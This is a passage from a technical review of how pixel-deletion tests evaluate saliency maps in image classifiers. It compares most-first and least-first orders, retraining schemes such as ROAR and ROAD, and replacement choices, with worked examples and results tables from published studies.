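A combined score leaves the deletion as it is and relies on the artifacts in the two orders to cancel. Other researchers have tried to repair the deletion. If the orders disagree mainly because deleted pixels disturb the network, a deletion that only removes evidence should make them agree, and the choice of order would matter much less.

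### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, made deletions familiar by training new networks on images that already had pixels missing. Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the mean colour.
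3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.

With a good map, the new network's accuracy should fall quickly. Hooker and colleagues ran the test on ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food-101, and trained five ResNet50 networks for each setting.

Retraining made a large difference when pixels were deleted at random. The network's accuracy on intact ImageNet photographs was 76.68%. It fell to 0.5% when a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels were replaced, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held most of the information needed to tell the classes apart, although the original network could not use it.

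Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative, and ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, the accuracy of a simple linear model still fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative inputs were removed.

Input gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random deletion on the photographs, and usually did worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad also failed to beat random deletion. Two variants did far better: squared SmoothGrad, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the image.

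Hooker and colleagues also tried the opposite test, "keep and retrain" (KAR), a form of least-first deletion that keeps the highest-scoring pixels, replaces the rest and retrains the model. They considered KAR much worse at telling saliency methods apart, because all the methods scored within a narrow range.

The range may be narrow because there is little room for improvement. A network retrained on a random 10% of the pixels reaches 63.53% accuracy. If no map can push accuracy above the 76.68% for intact images, keeping a map's top 10% of pixels can gain at most about 13 percentage points over random. Deleting the top 90%, by contrast, could lower accuracy from 63.53% almost to zero.

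### A different network

ROAR computes the maps on one network and measures accuracy on another. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

The argument is weaker when accuracy does not fall. Suppose a bird has a red crest and yellow feet, either of which identifies the species, and the original network uses only the crest. A faithful map highlights only the crest. After the crest is deleted, a new network can learn to use the feet, so accuracy stays the same. A map that highlights both would score better, although the original network did not use the feet. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing several deletion levels, because a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal that several features carried the same information, but this would not show which of them the original network used. *GANMEX*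 (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features.

Srinivas and Fleuret raised the same objection in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, but still used ROAR. They tested a nine-layer VGG network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Deleting pixels by FullGrad's scores lowered accuracy more than deleting them by the scores of Grad-CAM, input gradients, integrated gradients or squared SmoothGrad. FullGrad also did best in their least-first test, but that test used a different network and different images, without retraining. Both results support FullGrad, but they don't show whether the two orders generally agree.

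### Retraining favours compact deletions

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that a map can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the network. Its example uses images of two pixels, where the first determines the class and the second is random. One map points to whichever pixel the network supposedly relies on, which is sometimes the second. Another map always points to the first, so it contains no information about the network. It gets the better score because deleting the first pixel from every image leaves the retrained network nothing to learn from.

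The shape of the deleted area has a large effect. Song and colleagues compared two kinds of random deletion on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. One scattered the deleted pixels, and the other removed a single rectangle of the same area. The table shows accuracy after retraining.

| Random deletion | 10% deleted | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scattered pixels | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
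| One rectangle | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Removing the most important pixels first favours scattered maps if the network is not retrained, because their deletions disturb it more. Retraining reverses this bias and favours compact maps, because their deletions remove more information. A retrained network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but a large deleted rectangle may hide the whole bird.

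The same reasoning suggests that keep-and-retrain favours scattered maps, because scattered pixels give a rough impression of the whole image. If so, the two orders would still have opposite biases after retraining.

Song and colleagues then smoothed real saliency maps without using the image or the network, so the smoothing could not add any information about the network. They made 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three deletion levels. A slight blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of them, and a filter that gives each pixel the highest saliency value in its neighbourhood improved it in 74. Many of the differences were small.

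*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a similar effect. Its saliency method did slightly worse on ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, and smoothing its maps removed the difference.

These improvements could be genuine. A noisy map may contain the right information but rank individual pixels badly, and averaging neighbouring scores could correct the ranking. That explanation cannot apply to the random rectangles, which contain no information about the network. Part of the lead of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad may therefore come from removing whole objects.

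### The shape of the deleted area can reveal the class

Rong and colleagues found another problem with retraining. A new network can learn to recognise a class from the positions of the missing pixels. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, and the test blanks it out. The new network can then answer correctly from the position of the blank area.

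To measure this leak, they trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images from masks that showed only which pixels had been deleted. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

The leak raises accuracy in both orders, which worsens a map's most-first score and improves its least-first score. SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients fits this pattern. In tests that replaced deleted pixels with the mean colour and retrained the model, it was the worst of four related methods in most-first order and the best in least-first order.

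Rong and colleagues describe the leak using mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is everything the altered image reveals about the class, which limits the accuracy a new network can reach. On the right are:

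- what the altered image reveals to someone who already knows the mask
- plus what the mask reveals on its own
- minus what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered image.

The formula follows from counting the information in the image and the mask together in two ways, starting with the image or starting with the mask. Only the first term on the right describes the remaining pixels, so the test should measure that term.

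If every deleted pixel has the same colour, the altered image shows the mask almost perfectly. Seeing the mask separately then adds almost nothing, so the last term is close to zero and the whole leak counts towards the result. In the left-or-right example, with both sides equally common, the mask contains one bit of information, which is enough to determine the answer.

Rong and colleagues checked this by training a small network to spot replaced pixels. It made almost no mistakes when every replaced pixel had the mean colour. If the replacement hides the mask well, the last two terms nearly cancel.

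### Filling gaps from neighbouring pixels

Their replacement, noisy linear imputation, estimates each missing pixel as a weighted average of the eight pixels around it. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves their equations together. It then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a retrained network cannot recognise replaced pixels by their exact averages.

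One result suggests that noisy linear imputation hides some of the information leaked by the positions of the deleted pixels. After the top 10% of pixels, as ranked by SmoothGrad with integrated gradients, were deleted and the networks retrained, accuracy was 74.9% when the mean colour replaced the deleted pixels and 69.7% when noisy linear imputation did. The retrained networks had the same original pixels in both cases, but the mean colour also showed clearly which ones were missing.

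Rong and colleagues then ranked eight saliency methods under both removal orders and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The methods were integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and three averaged versions of each. The researchers also tried a generative network trained to fill in missing pixels.

| Images and network | Mean colour | Noisy linear | Generative network |
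| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Food-101, retrained | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Food-101, not retrained | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, noisy linear imputation made the rankings from the two removal orders agree much more closely, with or without retraining. SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients now ranked first of the four related methods in both orders.

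Retraining also made less difference once the deletion was repaired. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 in most-first order and from 0.09 to 0.94 in least-first order. Rong and colleagues therefore recommend skipping retraining. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds per saliency method, compared with more than an hour for ROAR.

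The results for Food-101 are less encouraging. Without retraining, as in ROAD, the better replacement removed the little agreement there had been between the two orders. Rong and colleagues note that many of the curves lay close together on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking. The negative correlation for the generative network is hard to explain if visible masks are the main cause of disagreement, because its replacements hid the mask best on CIFAR-10. But the network sometimes added new details and worked poorly when many pixels were missing.

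Rong and colleagues add that perfect agreement might not even be desirable, since a method could be particularly good at identifying irrelevant pixels.

ROAD also has a bias. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring a map improved its ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons. Directly neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so replacing an isolated pixel usually gives a value close to the original and removes little detail. Filling a large block from its edges removes far more. Scattered maps are therefore likely to look worse in most-first order, even if they rank the pixels well.

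### Training the network once

Brocki and Chung also trained their network on images with deletions, but they used the same network to make the maps and to test them. They trained it once, on a mixture of intact images and images with randomly blackened pixels and squares. The random deletions did not depend on any saliency method, so the network could not learn which mask shapes go with which class.

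This training lowered accuracy on intact images from 93.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10, from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food-101. Brocki and Chung tested the maps in both orders and reported the area between the two curves. The table shows some of the Food-101 results. Signed maps distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it, while unsigned maps show only how strong the evidence is.

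| Saliency map | Ordinary network | Network trained with deletions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Gradient × input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| SmoothGrad × input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad, unsigned | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Signed integrated gradients rose from eighth place to second among the nine versions tested, probably because the class score of a network trained this way rises at first when the least important pixels are removed first. But the two columns use maps from different networks, so some of the improvement may come from better maps instead of a better test. The combined area also does not show whether the two orders ranked the methods more similarly.

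This kind of training is also impractical for someone who wants to explain a network already in use, because they cannot replace it with one trained differently. F-Fidelity, a test by Zheng and colleagues (2025), takes less effort because it only fine-tunes the network. According to *AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026), F-Fidelity uses random masking and does not depend on the explanation being tested.

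There is also a principled argument for making deletions familiar to the network. According to *Back to the Baseline*, Hase, Xie and Bansal argued in 2021 that a network's output for an unfamiliar image depends partly on the random values it started training with. People who read a saliency map do not expect it to reflect those random values.

### Removing information while staying realistic

A good replacement has to remove the evidence and keep the image familiar to the network. *Back to the Baseline* measured both for a range of replacements, including noise, single colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and images that kept only part of their fine or coarse detail. It measured removal by how far the network's raw class scores fell, and familiarity by the distance to the most similar training image in the network's internal representation. Among the existing replacements, those that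 removed more information also made the images less familiar.

Realistic generated content may not avoid this trade-off. Suppose a network recognises a husky by the snow in the background. A faithful map ranks the snow first, so the test deletes it, and an image generator fills the gap with more snow. The network's output hardly changes, so the faithful map gets a bad score. When the test later deletes the dog, the generator may replace it with more snow, which adds evidence for the class. Blücher and colleagues' recommendation to use diffusion for most-first tests is therefore weaker when a network relies on the background.

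*Back to the Baseline* proposes searching for a replacement image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer but keeps the dataset's average mix of coarse and fine detail. This gave a better balance between removing information and keeping the input familiar to the network than existing replacements did. However, the search may not find the best possible image, and each network needs its own replacement.

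The trade-off also affects the two orders differently. In *Back to the Baseline*, 80% of the deletion score came from a few steps in which the images were still fairly familiar, and the result for insertion was the opposite. A least-first test therefore needs a replacement that works even when most of the image is gone.

### Replacing pixels with adversarial ones

Hsieh and colleagues avoid visible replacements. Their method, AIM, first makes an adversarial copy of the whole image, with changes just strong enough to reduce accuracy on such copies to about chance. The test then copies pixels from this version into the original, in most-first or least-first order.

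They compared AIM with zeros and with a ROAD-style replacement. The image tests used three networks on each of three datasets: ImageNet, photographs of pets, and brain scans. The table shows average scores for four of the maps when up to half the pixels were replaced. Both columns for each replacement are scaled so that higher is better.

| Map | Zeros, most-first | Zeros, least-first | ROAD-style, most-first | ROAD-style, least-first | AIM, most-first | AIM, least-first |
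| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.762 | 0.788 | 0.800 | 0.783 | 0.724 | 0.808 |
| Input gradients | 0.826 | 0.484 | 0.713 | 0.711 | 0.667 | 0.694 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.843 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.724 | 0.672 | 0.721 |
| Random | 0.763 | 0.226 | 0.535 | 0.487 | 0.527 | 0.473 |

When removed pixels are replaced with zeros, removing the most important pixels first puts both gradient methods above Grad-CAM, which is indistinguishable from a random map. Removing the least important first puts Grad-CAM far ahead. With either of the other replacements, Grad-CAM leads in both orders and the random map comes last.

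Hsieh and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between the two orders. Averaged over the three networks, the results were:

| Images | Zeros | ROAD-style | AIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pets | −0.20 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet | −0.49 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Brain scans | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

AIM gave more consistent results, but the ROAD-style replacement did better on all three ImageNet networks. AIM had the highest correlation in 30 of the 48 set-ups, which also included audio and recordings of brain activity.

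However, an adversarial copy does not delete anything. A person would still see the dog's ears, and the test shows only that small, deliberately harmful changes to them affect the network. This is a reasonable measure of sensitivity, but it may identify different pixels from a test that removes the ears.

Hsieh and colleagues also check that random maps score about the same in both orders. On images, replacing pixels with zeros passes this check as easily as AIM does. Random deletion gives the same average curve in both orders whatever the replacement, so passing the check does not show that a replacement is free of artifacts.

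### How much the order still matters

Better replacements remove the worst contradictions between the two orders. The orders often gave unrelated or even opposite rankings when deleted pixels were replaced with zeros or the mean colour. With gentler replacements, the correlation between the rankings was usually between 0.5 and 0.8, except on brain scans and Food-101.

Even with a correlation of 0.6, the two orders would typically give opposite rankings for roughly a quarter of the 28 possible pairs among eight methods.

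The two orders may also agree in Hsieh and colleagues' image tests mostly because both easily separate coarse maps from fine-grained ones. Four of the eight methods were versions of Grad-CAM, which produce coarse maps, and four were gradient methods, which produce fine-grained ones. If both orders ranked all the coarse maps above all the fine-grained ones, but ranked the four methods within each group at random, the expected correlation would be 0.76, close to the 0.78 for the ROAD-style replacement on ImageNet. Rong and colleagues compared only gradient-based methods, and their correlations on Food-101 may be lower because similar methods are harder to rank consistently.

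Even agreement on the easy distinction could be partly due to a shared bias. ROAD-style replacement removes more information from compact areas than from scattered pixels, which should favor coarse maps in most-first order. In least-first order, it should favor maps whose lowest-scoring pixels are scattered, so the coarse maps' lead in that order is better evidence for them.

A good replacement for the removed pixels therefore makes the choice of order matter less when comparing Grad-CAM with input gradients, though the order can still affect which of two versions of the same gradient method scores better.

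## Whether the two orders test the same property

Better replacements for the removed pixels make the two orders agree more, but some disagreement remains. Artifacts could still be causing it, or the two orders could measure different properties. Small invented networks help distinguish these explanations because we can define them to have no artifacts.

### When the two orders must agree

Suppose an image has n patches, and each adds a fixed amount to the output regardless of which other patches are present. Deleting a patch subtracts only that amount. Let L(k) be the output after deleting the k patches ranked least important, and M(k) the output after deleting the k patches ranked most important.

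After k least-first deletions, the top n − k patches remain. After n − k most-first deletions, those same patches are gone and the other k remain. Together, the two altered images contain every patch exactly once, so

L(k) + M(n − k) = f(x) + f(z),

where x is the intact image and z the image with every patch replaced. The right-hand side does not depend on the ranking. Averaging over k = 0, …, n gives

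least-first area + most-first area = f(x) + f(z).

If one map's least-first area is larger than another's, its most-first area must be smaller by the same amount, as in the four-patch example, where each map's two areas add up to 1.

The orders can also agree when the network does not add up its evidence. Suppose a network recognises a class from any two of three patches. However we divide the patches into two sets, one set gives an output of 1 and the other gives 0, so the two outputs always sum to 1.

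The rule can fail when the output is a simple nonlinear function, such as the square of the sum in the four-patch example.

| Ranking | Most-first area | Least-first area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.292 | 0.492 |
| Top two swapped | 0.318 | 0.478 |
| Bottom two swapped | 0.298 | 0.458 |

The correct map still does best in both orders, but the two flawed maps swap ranks between the two orders. Squaring magnifies changes made while the output is high. At that stage a most-first test deletes the top patches and a least-first test deletes the bottom ones, so each order penalises mistakes at its own end more heavily. This can also happen in ordinary tests, because class probabilities are a nonlinear function of the raw class scores.

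### How interactions separate the two areas

In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) worked out exactly how the areas under the deletion and insertion curves depend on interactions between inputs. They studied models that predict a number, such as a house price, but the algebra also applies to images.

They split the output into one contribution Δᵤ for every group u of inputs. For a single patch, Δᵤ is what the patch adds to a fully replaced image. For a pair, it is what the two patches add together beyond their separate contributions, and it is negative if they overlap. Let first(u) be the rank of the group's highest-scoring member and last(u) the rank of its lowest-scoring member, with rank 1 at the top. Apart from a constant for the fully replaced image, the sums of the recorded outputs are

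least-first sum = Σ (n + 1 − last(u)) · Δᵤ

most-first sum = Σ first(u) · Δᵤ.

A group's joint contribution lasts only while all its members are present. It therefore disappears when least-first deletion removes the group's lowest-ranked member, or when most-first deletion removes its highest-ranked one. When the group is a single patch, these are the same member, so its weights in the two tests add up to n + 1, which again gives the constant sum. For a larger group, the two tests depend on different members.

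Hama and colleagues also proved that if the output is a strictly increasing function of a plain sum, ranking inputs by their Shapley values gives the best insertion curve. This covers the squared example, where the correct map still ranked first. They used a three-input example to show that the guarantee no longer holds when there are real interactions between inputs.

Suppose patches P, Q and T add 3, 2 and 1 to the output on their own, but P and Q overlap by 1.5, so the full output is 4.5. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, which gives the ranking PQT. In least-first order, where a higher total is better, the recorded outputs add up to 11 for PQT and 11.5 for PTQ, so PTQ is better. In most-first order, where a lower total is better, they add up to 8.5 and 9.5, so PQT is better. No ranking of the three patches is best in both orders, because T adds more than Q when P is present but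 less than Q when P is gone.

### Either patch suffices, or the network needs both

The disagreement is easiest to see with four patches, A, B, C and D, of which only A and B hold evidence. One map correctly ranks them ABCD, and the other ranks them ACDB, which wrongly puts B last. The output is 1 if the network recognises the class and 0 otherwise.

| Network | Ranking | Most-first outputs | Area | Least-first outputs | Area |
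| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or B suffices | ABCD | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 |
| A or B suffices | ACDB | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 |
| Needs A and B | ABCD | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 |
| Needs A and B | ACDB | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 |

When either patch is enough, only the most-first test detects that the second map missed B, because the least-first test keeps A until the end and A alone preserves the class. When the network needs both patches, only the least-first test detects the mistake, because in the most-first test deleting A destroys the class wherever B is ranked.

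A set of patches is necessary if the network stops predicting the class when they are removed, and sufficient if the network still predicts the class when only they remain. Most-first deletion tests whether the top of the ranking is necessary, while least-first deletion tests whether it is sufficient. Patch A is sufficient but not necessary for the first network, so a map that highlights only A passes only the least-first test. For the second network, A is necessary but not sufficient, so the same map passes only the most-first test.

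The formulas of Hama and colleagues also give the random baseline, which is 0.67 for the first network and 0.33 for the second. The ACDB map ranks a relevant patch first, but for each network it scores worse than random in the order that reveals its mistake. The difference between the two areas is 0.4 for ABCD and 0 for ACDB with both networks. A combined score is therefore lower when the map misses a patch, whichever network is used, but we cannot tell from it whether the network needed one patch or two.

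Photographs with several objects of the same class come close to the first case. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz and colleagues use such photographs to compare a map made by DAVE with their own, which is designed to mark pixels sufficient to preserve the output. They attribute their map's behavior on these photographs to this goal, not to a failure to locate the objects. If one dog is enough for the class "dog", a map of sufficient pixels does not need to mark a second one.

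### Duplicated evidence and the shape of a map

Neighbouring pixels often show nearly the same thing, so cases where either one suffices should be common at small scales. Suppose A₁ and A₂ are neighbouring patches with the same evidence, and B₁ and B₂ are another such pair. The network adds 0.5 to the output if it sees at least one A patch and 0.5 if it sees at least one B patch. All four patches matter equally, so neither of these maps is wrong:

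| Map | Ranking | Most-first area | Least-first area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compact | A₁ A₂ B₁ B₂ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Scattered | A₁ B₁ A₂ B₂ | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Most-first order therefore prefers the compact map, and least-first order prefers the scattered one.

*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) makes a similar argument about a picture of a ship. One map's high-scoring area completely covers important parts of the picture, so most-first deletion can remove the ship's whole outline, and the map does well. Least-first deletion with the same map removes the entire sky. A second map's high-scoring and low-scoring areas share more information, so deletion never removes any part of the picture completely, and this map does better in least-first order. The paper regards the opposite rankings as justified.

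The effect of duplicated evidence fits what Song and colleagues found after retraining. Without retraining, the artifacts from crudely replacing the removed pixels shift the results in the opposite direction. The two effects can partly cancel in a real test, so close agreement between the two orders does not show that either effect is small.

### Using the sum as a check

For a network that adds up its evidence, the two areas should sum to f(x) + f(z). This sum is close to 1 if the network's score for the class is near 1 on the original image and near 0 on the fully replaced one. In the example with patches A and B, the sum is 1.2 or 1.6 when either patch suffices and 0.8 or 0.4 when both are necessary.

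Hama and colleagues give both areas for one photograph of an albatross, which an EfficientNet-B0 (a convolutional network) classified correctly and confidently. They used the same saliency map with four different replacements for the removed pixels.

| Replacement | Most-first area | Insertion area | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0.270 | 0.201 | 0.471 |
| White | 0.366 | 0.175 | 0.541 |
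| Mean colour | 0.663 | 0.187 | 0.850 |
| Blur | 0.981 | 0.740 | 1.721 |

With the three plain colours, the sum is below 1. This could mean that the network needs several parts of the bird at once, but artifacts would also lower both areas. The sum changes a lot between black and the mean colour, so the shortfall depends heavily on the replacement. With blur, the most-first area of 0.981 suggests that the network still recognised the bird in the blurred picture, so f(z) was high and we should compare the sum with a number close to 2.

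### Separate scores for text

Researchers who work on text often score the two properties separately. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two scores for a rationale, which is a selection of words meant to explain a prediction. If m is the probability of the predicted class, x the text and r the rationale, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

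sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

A high comprehensiveness score is good, because removing the rationale should lower the probability of the model's prediction. A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because the rationale alone should preserve the prediction. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Comprehensiveness therefore samples the first half of the curve produced by removing the most important words first, while sufficiency samples the last half of the curve produced by removing the least important words first.

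They compared gradients, LIME and attention (the weights with which the model combines the words) as ways of scoring words. Gradients had better comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, but attention had better sufficiency on five. On film reviews, for example, gradients scored 0.142 on comprehensiveness and attention 0.129, while on sufficiency, where lower is better, attention scored 0.097 and gradients 0.112.

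Sharp edges in an image cannot explain this disagreement because the datasets are text, though a text with missing words may still be unfamiliar to the model. The disagreement is also small, as attention led in sufficiency by only 0.009 to 0.015 on those five datasets. The two scores agreed on the best method for all seven datasets, which was LIME on six and gradients on the seventh.

### Agreement on individual cases and on methods

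Hama and colleagues also compared the two tests on a model that predicts a mass from 16 measurements of a particle collision. For each of 2,000 collisions, they replaced the inputs one at a time with those of a reference point. They correlated the insertion and deletion scores across collisions, with both scores defined so that higher is better.

| Reference point | Kernel SHAP | Integrated gradients |
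| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar collision with a very different prediction | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Average of all collisions | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Random collision | −0.28 | −0.30 |

The model stayed the same, so changing the reference was enough to turn strong agreement into mild disagreement. Part of the shift has a real cause, since deletion has less room to lower a predicted mass, which cannot be negative, than insertion has to raise it. Another part looks like an artifact. In one case, a mixture of two collisions produced an extreme output that neither real collision would have given.

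Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, still had the best average in both tests with all three references. The same method can therefore score best on average in both tests even when the tests rank individual explanations differently.

### A reversed ranking on CIFAR-10

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues found a much stronger disagreement. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and deleted up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each of the 10,000 test images, replacing them with either the mean colour or random colours.

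The tested methods were gradient magnitude, gradient × input, SHAP (here a fast estimate of Shapley values) and deep Taylor decomposition, a method related to LRP. The control was an edge detector, whose maps depend only on the image, not on the network.

When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient × input did best with the mean colour as the replacement, and SHAP did best with random colours. When the least important pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best with both replacements, SHAP came third and gradient × input came last. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the two orders do not measure the same thing.

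The edge detector's success makes it hard to attribute this disagreement to a conflict between two kinds of faithfulness. Tomsett and colleagues suggest two other causes. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition give low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information. Replacing the pixels along an edge with the mean colour also fails to erase the edge, which hurts the same maps in most-first order. Both maps' most-first scores improved with random colours, which supports this explanation.

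The other cause is the sign of the scores. The least-first test of SHAP and gradient × input began with pixels that count against the class, and both methods did worse than random. The network was at least 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing evidence against the class could hardly raise the output. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, both methods beat random in least-first order. Ranking pixels by absolute score would instead have tested whether the lowest-ranked pixels have little effect in either direction.

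Tomsett and colleagues also measured how consistently each test ranked the methods from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

It is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Without the edge detector, the values after 100 deletions were:

| Order | Mean colour | Random colours |
| --- | --- | --- |
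| Most-first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least-first | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Researchers often regard α values below 0.65 as unreliable. The averages over 10,000 images are precise, but they are little help in predicting which method will score best on the next image. Some methods may really work better on some images than on others, so a low α doesn't necessarily mean the test is noisy.

### Two opposite correlations

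For each method, Tomsett and colleagues correlated the most-first and least-first scores across images. The correlations ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. Both scores measure the average fall in output, which should be large in most-first order and small in least-first order. A positive correlation therefore means images with a good score in one order tend to have a bad score in the other.

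This is probably because some images are easier to disturb than others, whichever pixels the test deletes. With an additive network and a complete test, the two falls would sum to f(x) − f(z). If that sum were the same for every image, the correlation would be −1, so a correlation of 0.77 is further from agreement than one of 0.11.

Gevaert and colleagues found strong negative correlations between most-first and least-first versions of the same test on eight image datasets. They used the average output as the score, which should be low in most-first order and high in least-first order, so a negative correlation means the two versions agree. They concluded that the versions are largely redundant and that running only one would save computing time.

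The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results. Gevaert and colleagues used raw class scores and only images that the network classified correctly, while Tomsett and colleagues used probabilities and the whole test set. They also used different networks and mostly different saliency methods. In both studies, each correlation was computed across images for one saliency method, not across methods.

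Most of the other pairs of tests that Gevaert and colleagues compared had fairly low correlations, which they take as a sign that the tests measure different aspects of a map. One of these tests, instead of deleting pixels, adds an adversarial patch that changes the network's decision, then measures how far the map's top pixels overlap with the patch. Coarse maps tended to do better on this test, and the results looked complementary to those from most-first deletion. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the patch test may favour coarse maps because it treats the whole patch as equally important. They mention necessity and sufficiency as a possible way to describe what the tests measure, but leave this to future research.

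Gevaert and colleagues note that deleting the least important pixels first is equivalent to inserting the most important first only when both tests run to the end. Deleting just the bottom 15% of pixels shows whether the other 85% are sufficient, which is a weak requirement. An insertion test that stops after restoring the top 15% shows whether that small set is sufficient.

### Disagreement without deletion

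Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, tested maps without deleting any pixels. They combined two photographs from the target class and two from other classes into a mosaic, then measured the share of the map's positive score that fell on the target photographs, which they call precision.

With a ResNet50, precision ranked the saliency methods fairly consistently across mosaics. Krippendorff's α was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for mosaics from all ImageNet classes. With VGG11 it stayed below 0.6. The ResNet50 values are much higher than those of Tomsett and colleagues. Deletion may make tests less consistent, but the gap could also arise because the networks and saliency methods differed, and because finding the right photograph in a mosaic is easier than ranking the pixels within a photograph.

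Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a test is right. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map with a single highlighted pixel could get a perfect score.

Fresz and colleagues' other measures often ranked the methods differently. B-cos, a type of network that produces its own maps, had high precision but a specificity close to zero. Specificity here is the share of scores on the wrong photographs that are negative, and B-cos gives hardly any negative scores. Tests can therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to deletion artifacts. Fresz and colleagues did not compare the two deletion orders, so their results don't establish how much of the disagreement between those orders is genuine.

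### Telling a real difference from an artifact

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons why tests of faithfulness might disagree. Researchers may define faithfulness differently, test different claims about the network, or measure the same claim with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing tests in a common form and argue that testing different claims best explains their differences. In their scheme, comprehensiveness and AOPC test whether the output depends on the selected features, while sufficiency and insertion test whether those features can support it.

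The small examples above support them, since the two orders disagree there without any measurement error. But we can't tell from a difference in definitions alone how much of the disagreement on real networks it causes. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of the claim or part of the measurement. Black is part of the claim if a map is meant to describe what happens when pixels turn black, but its side effects are errors if it merely stands in for "missing".

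Disagreement between the two orders should also be compared with the variation within each order, because changing the set-up changes the results even when the order stays the same. Blücher and colleagues found 17 different rankings in most-first order alone. In Tomsett and colleagues' study, the correlations between most-first scores with the two replacements were only 0.57 to 0.77, although the test deleted the same pixels. The best evidence that artifacts cause much of the disagreement between the orders is that it shrinks when the replacement improves. In the ROAD experiments on CIFAR-10, a better replacement raised the correlation between the two orders' rankings from about 0 to about 0.6.

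Side effects of replacing the deleted pixels may cause the remaining disagreement between the two orders, even when the replacement is a good one. A cleaner experiment would use images with two artificial marks and train two networks, one to recognize a class when either mark is present and the other only when both are. If a map misses one mark, its most-first score should get worse only with the first network, and its least-first score only with the second. Any other change in the scores would have to come from the deletion itself or from a network that had not learned the intended rule.

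## How much of the measured change is artifact

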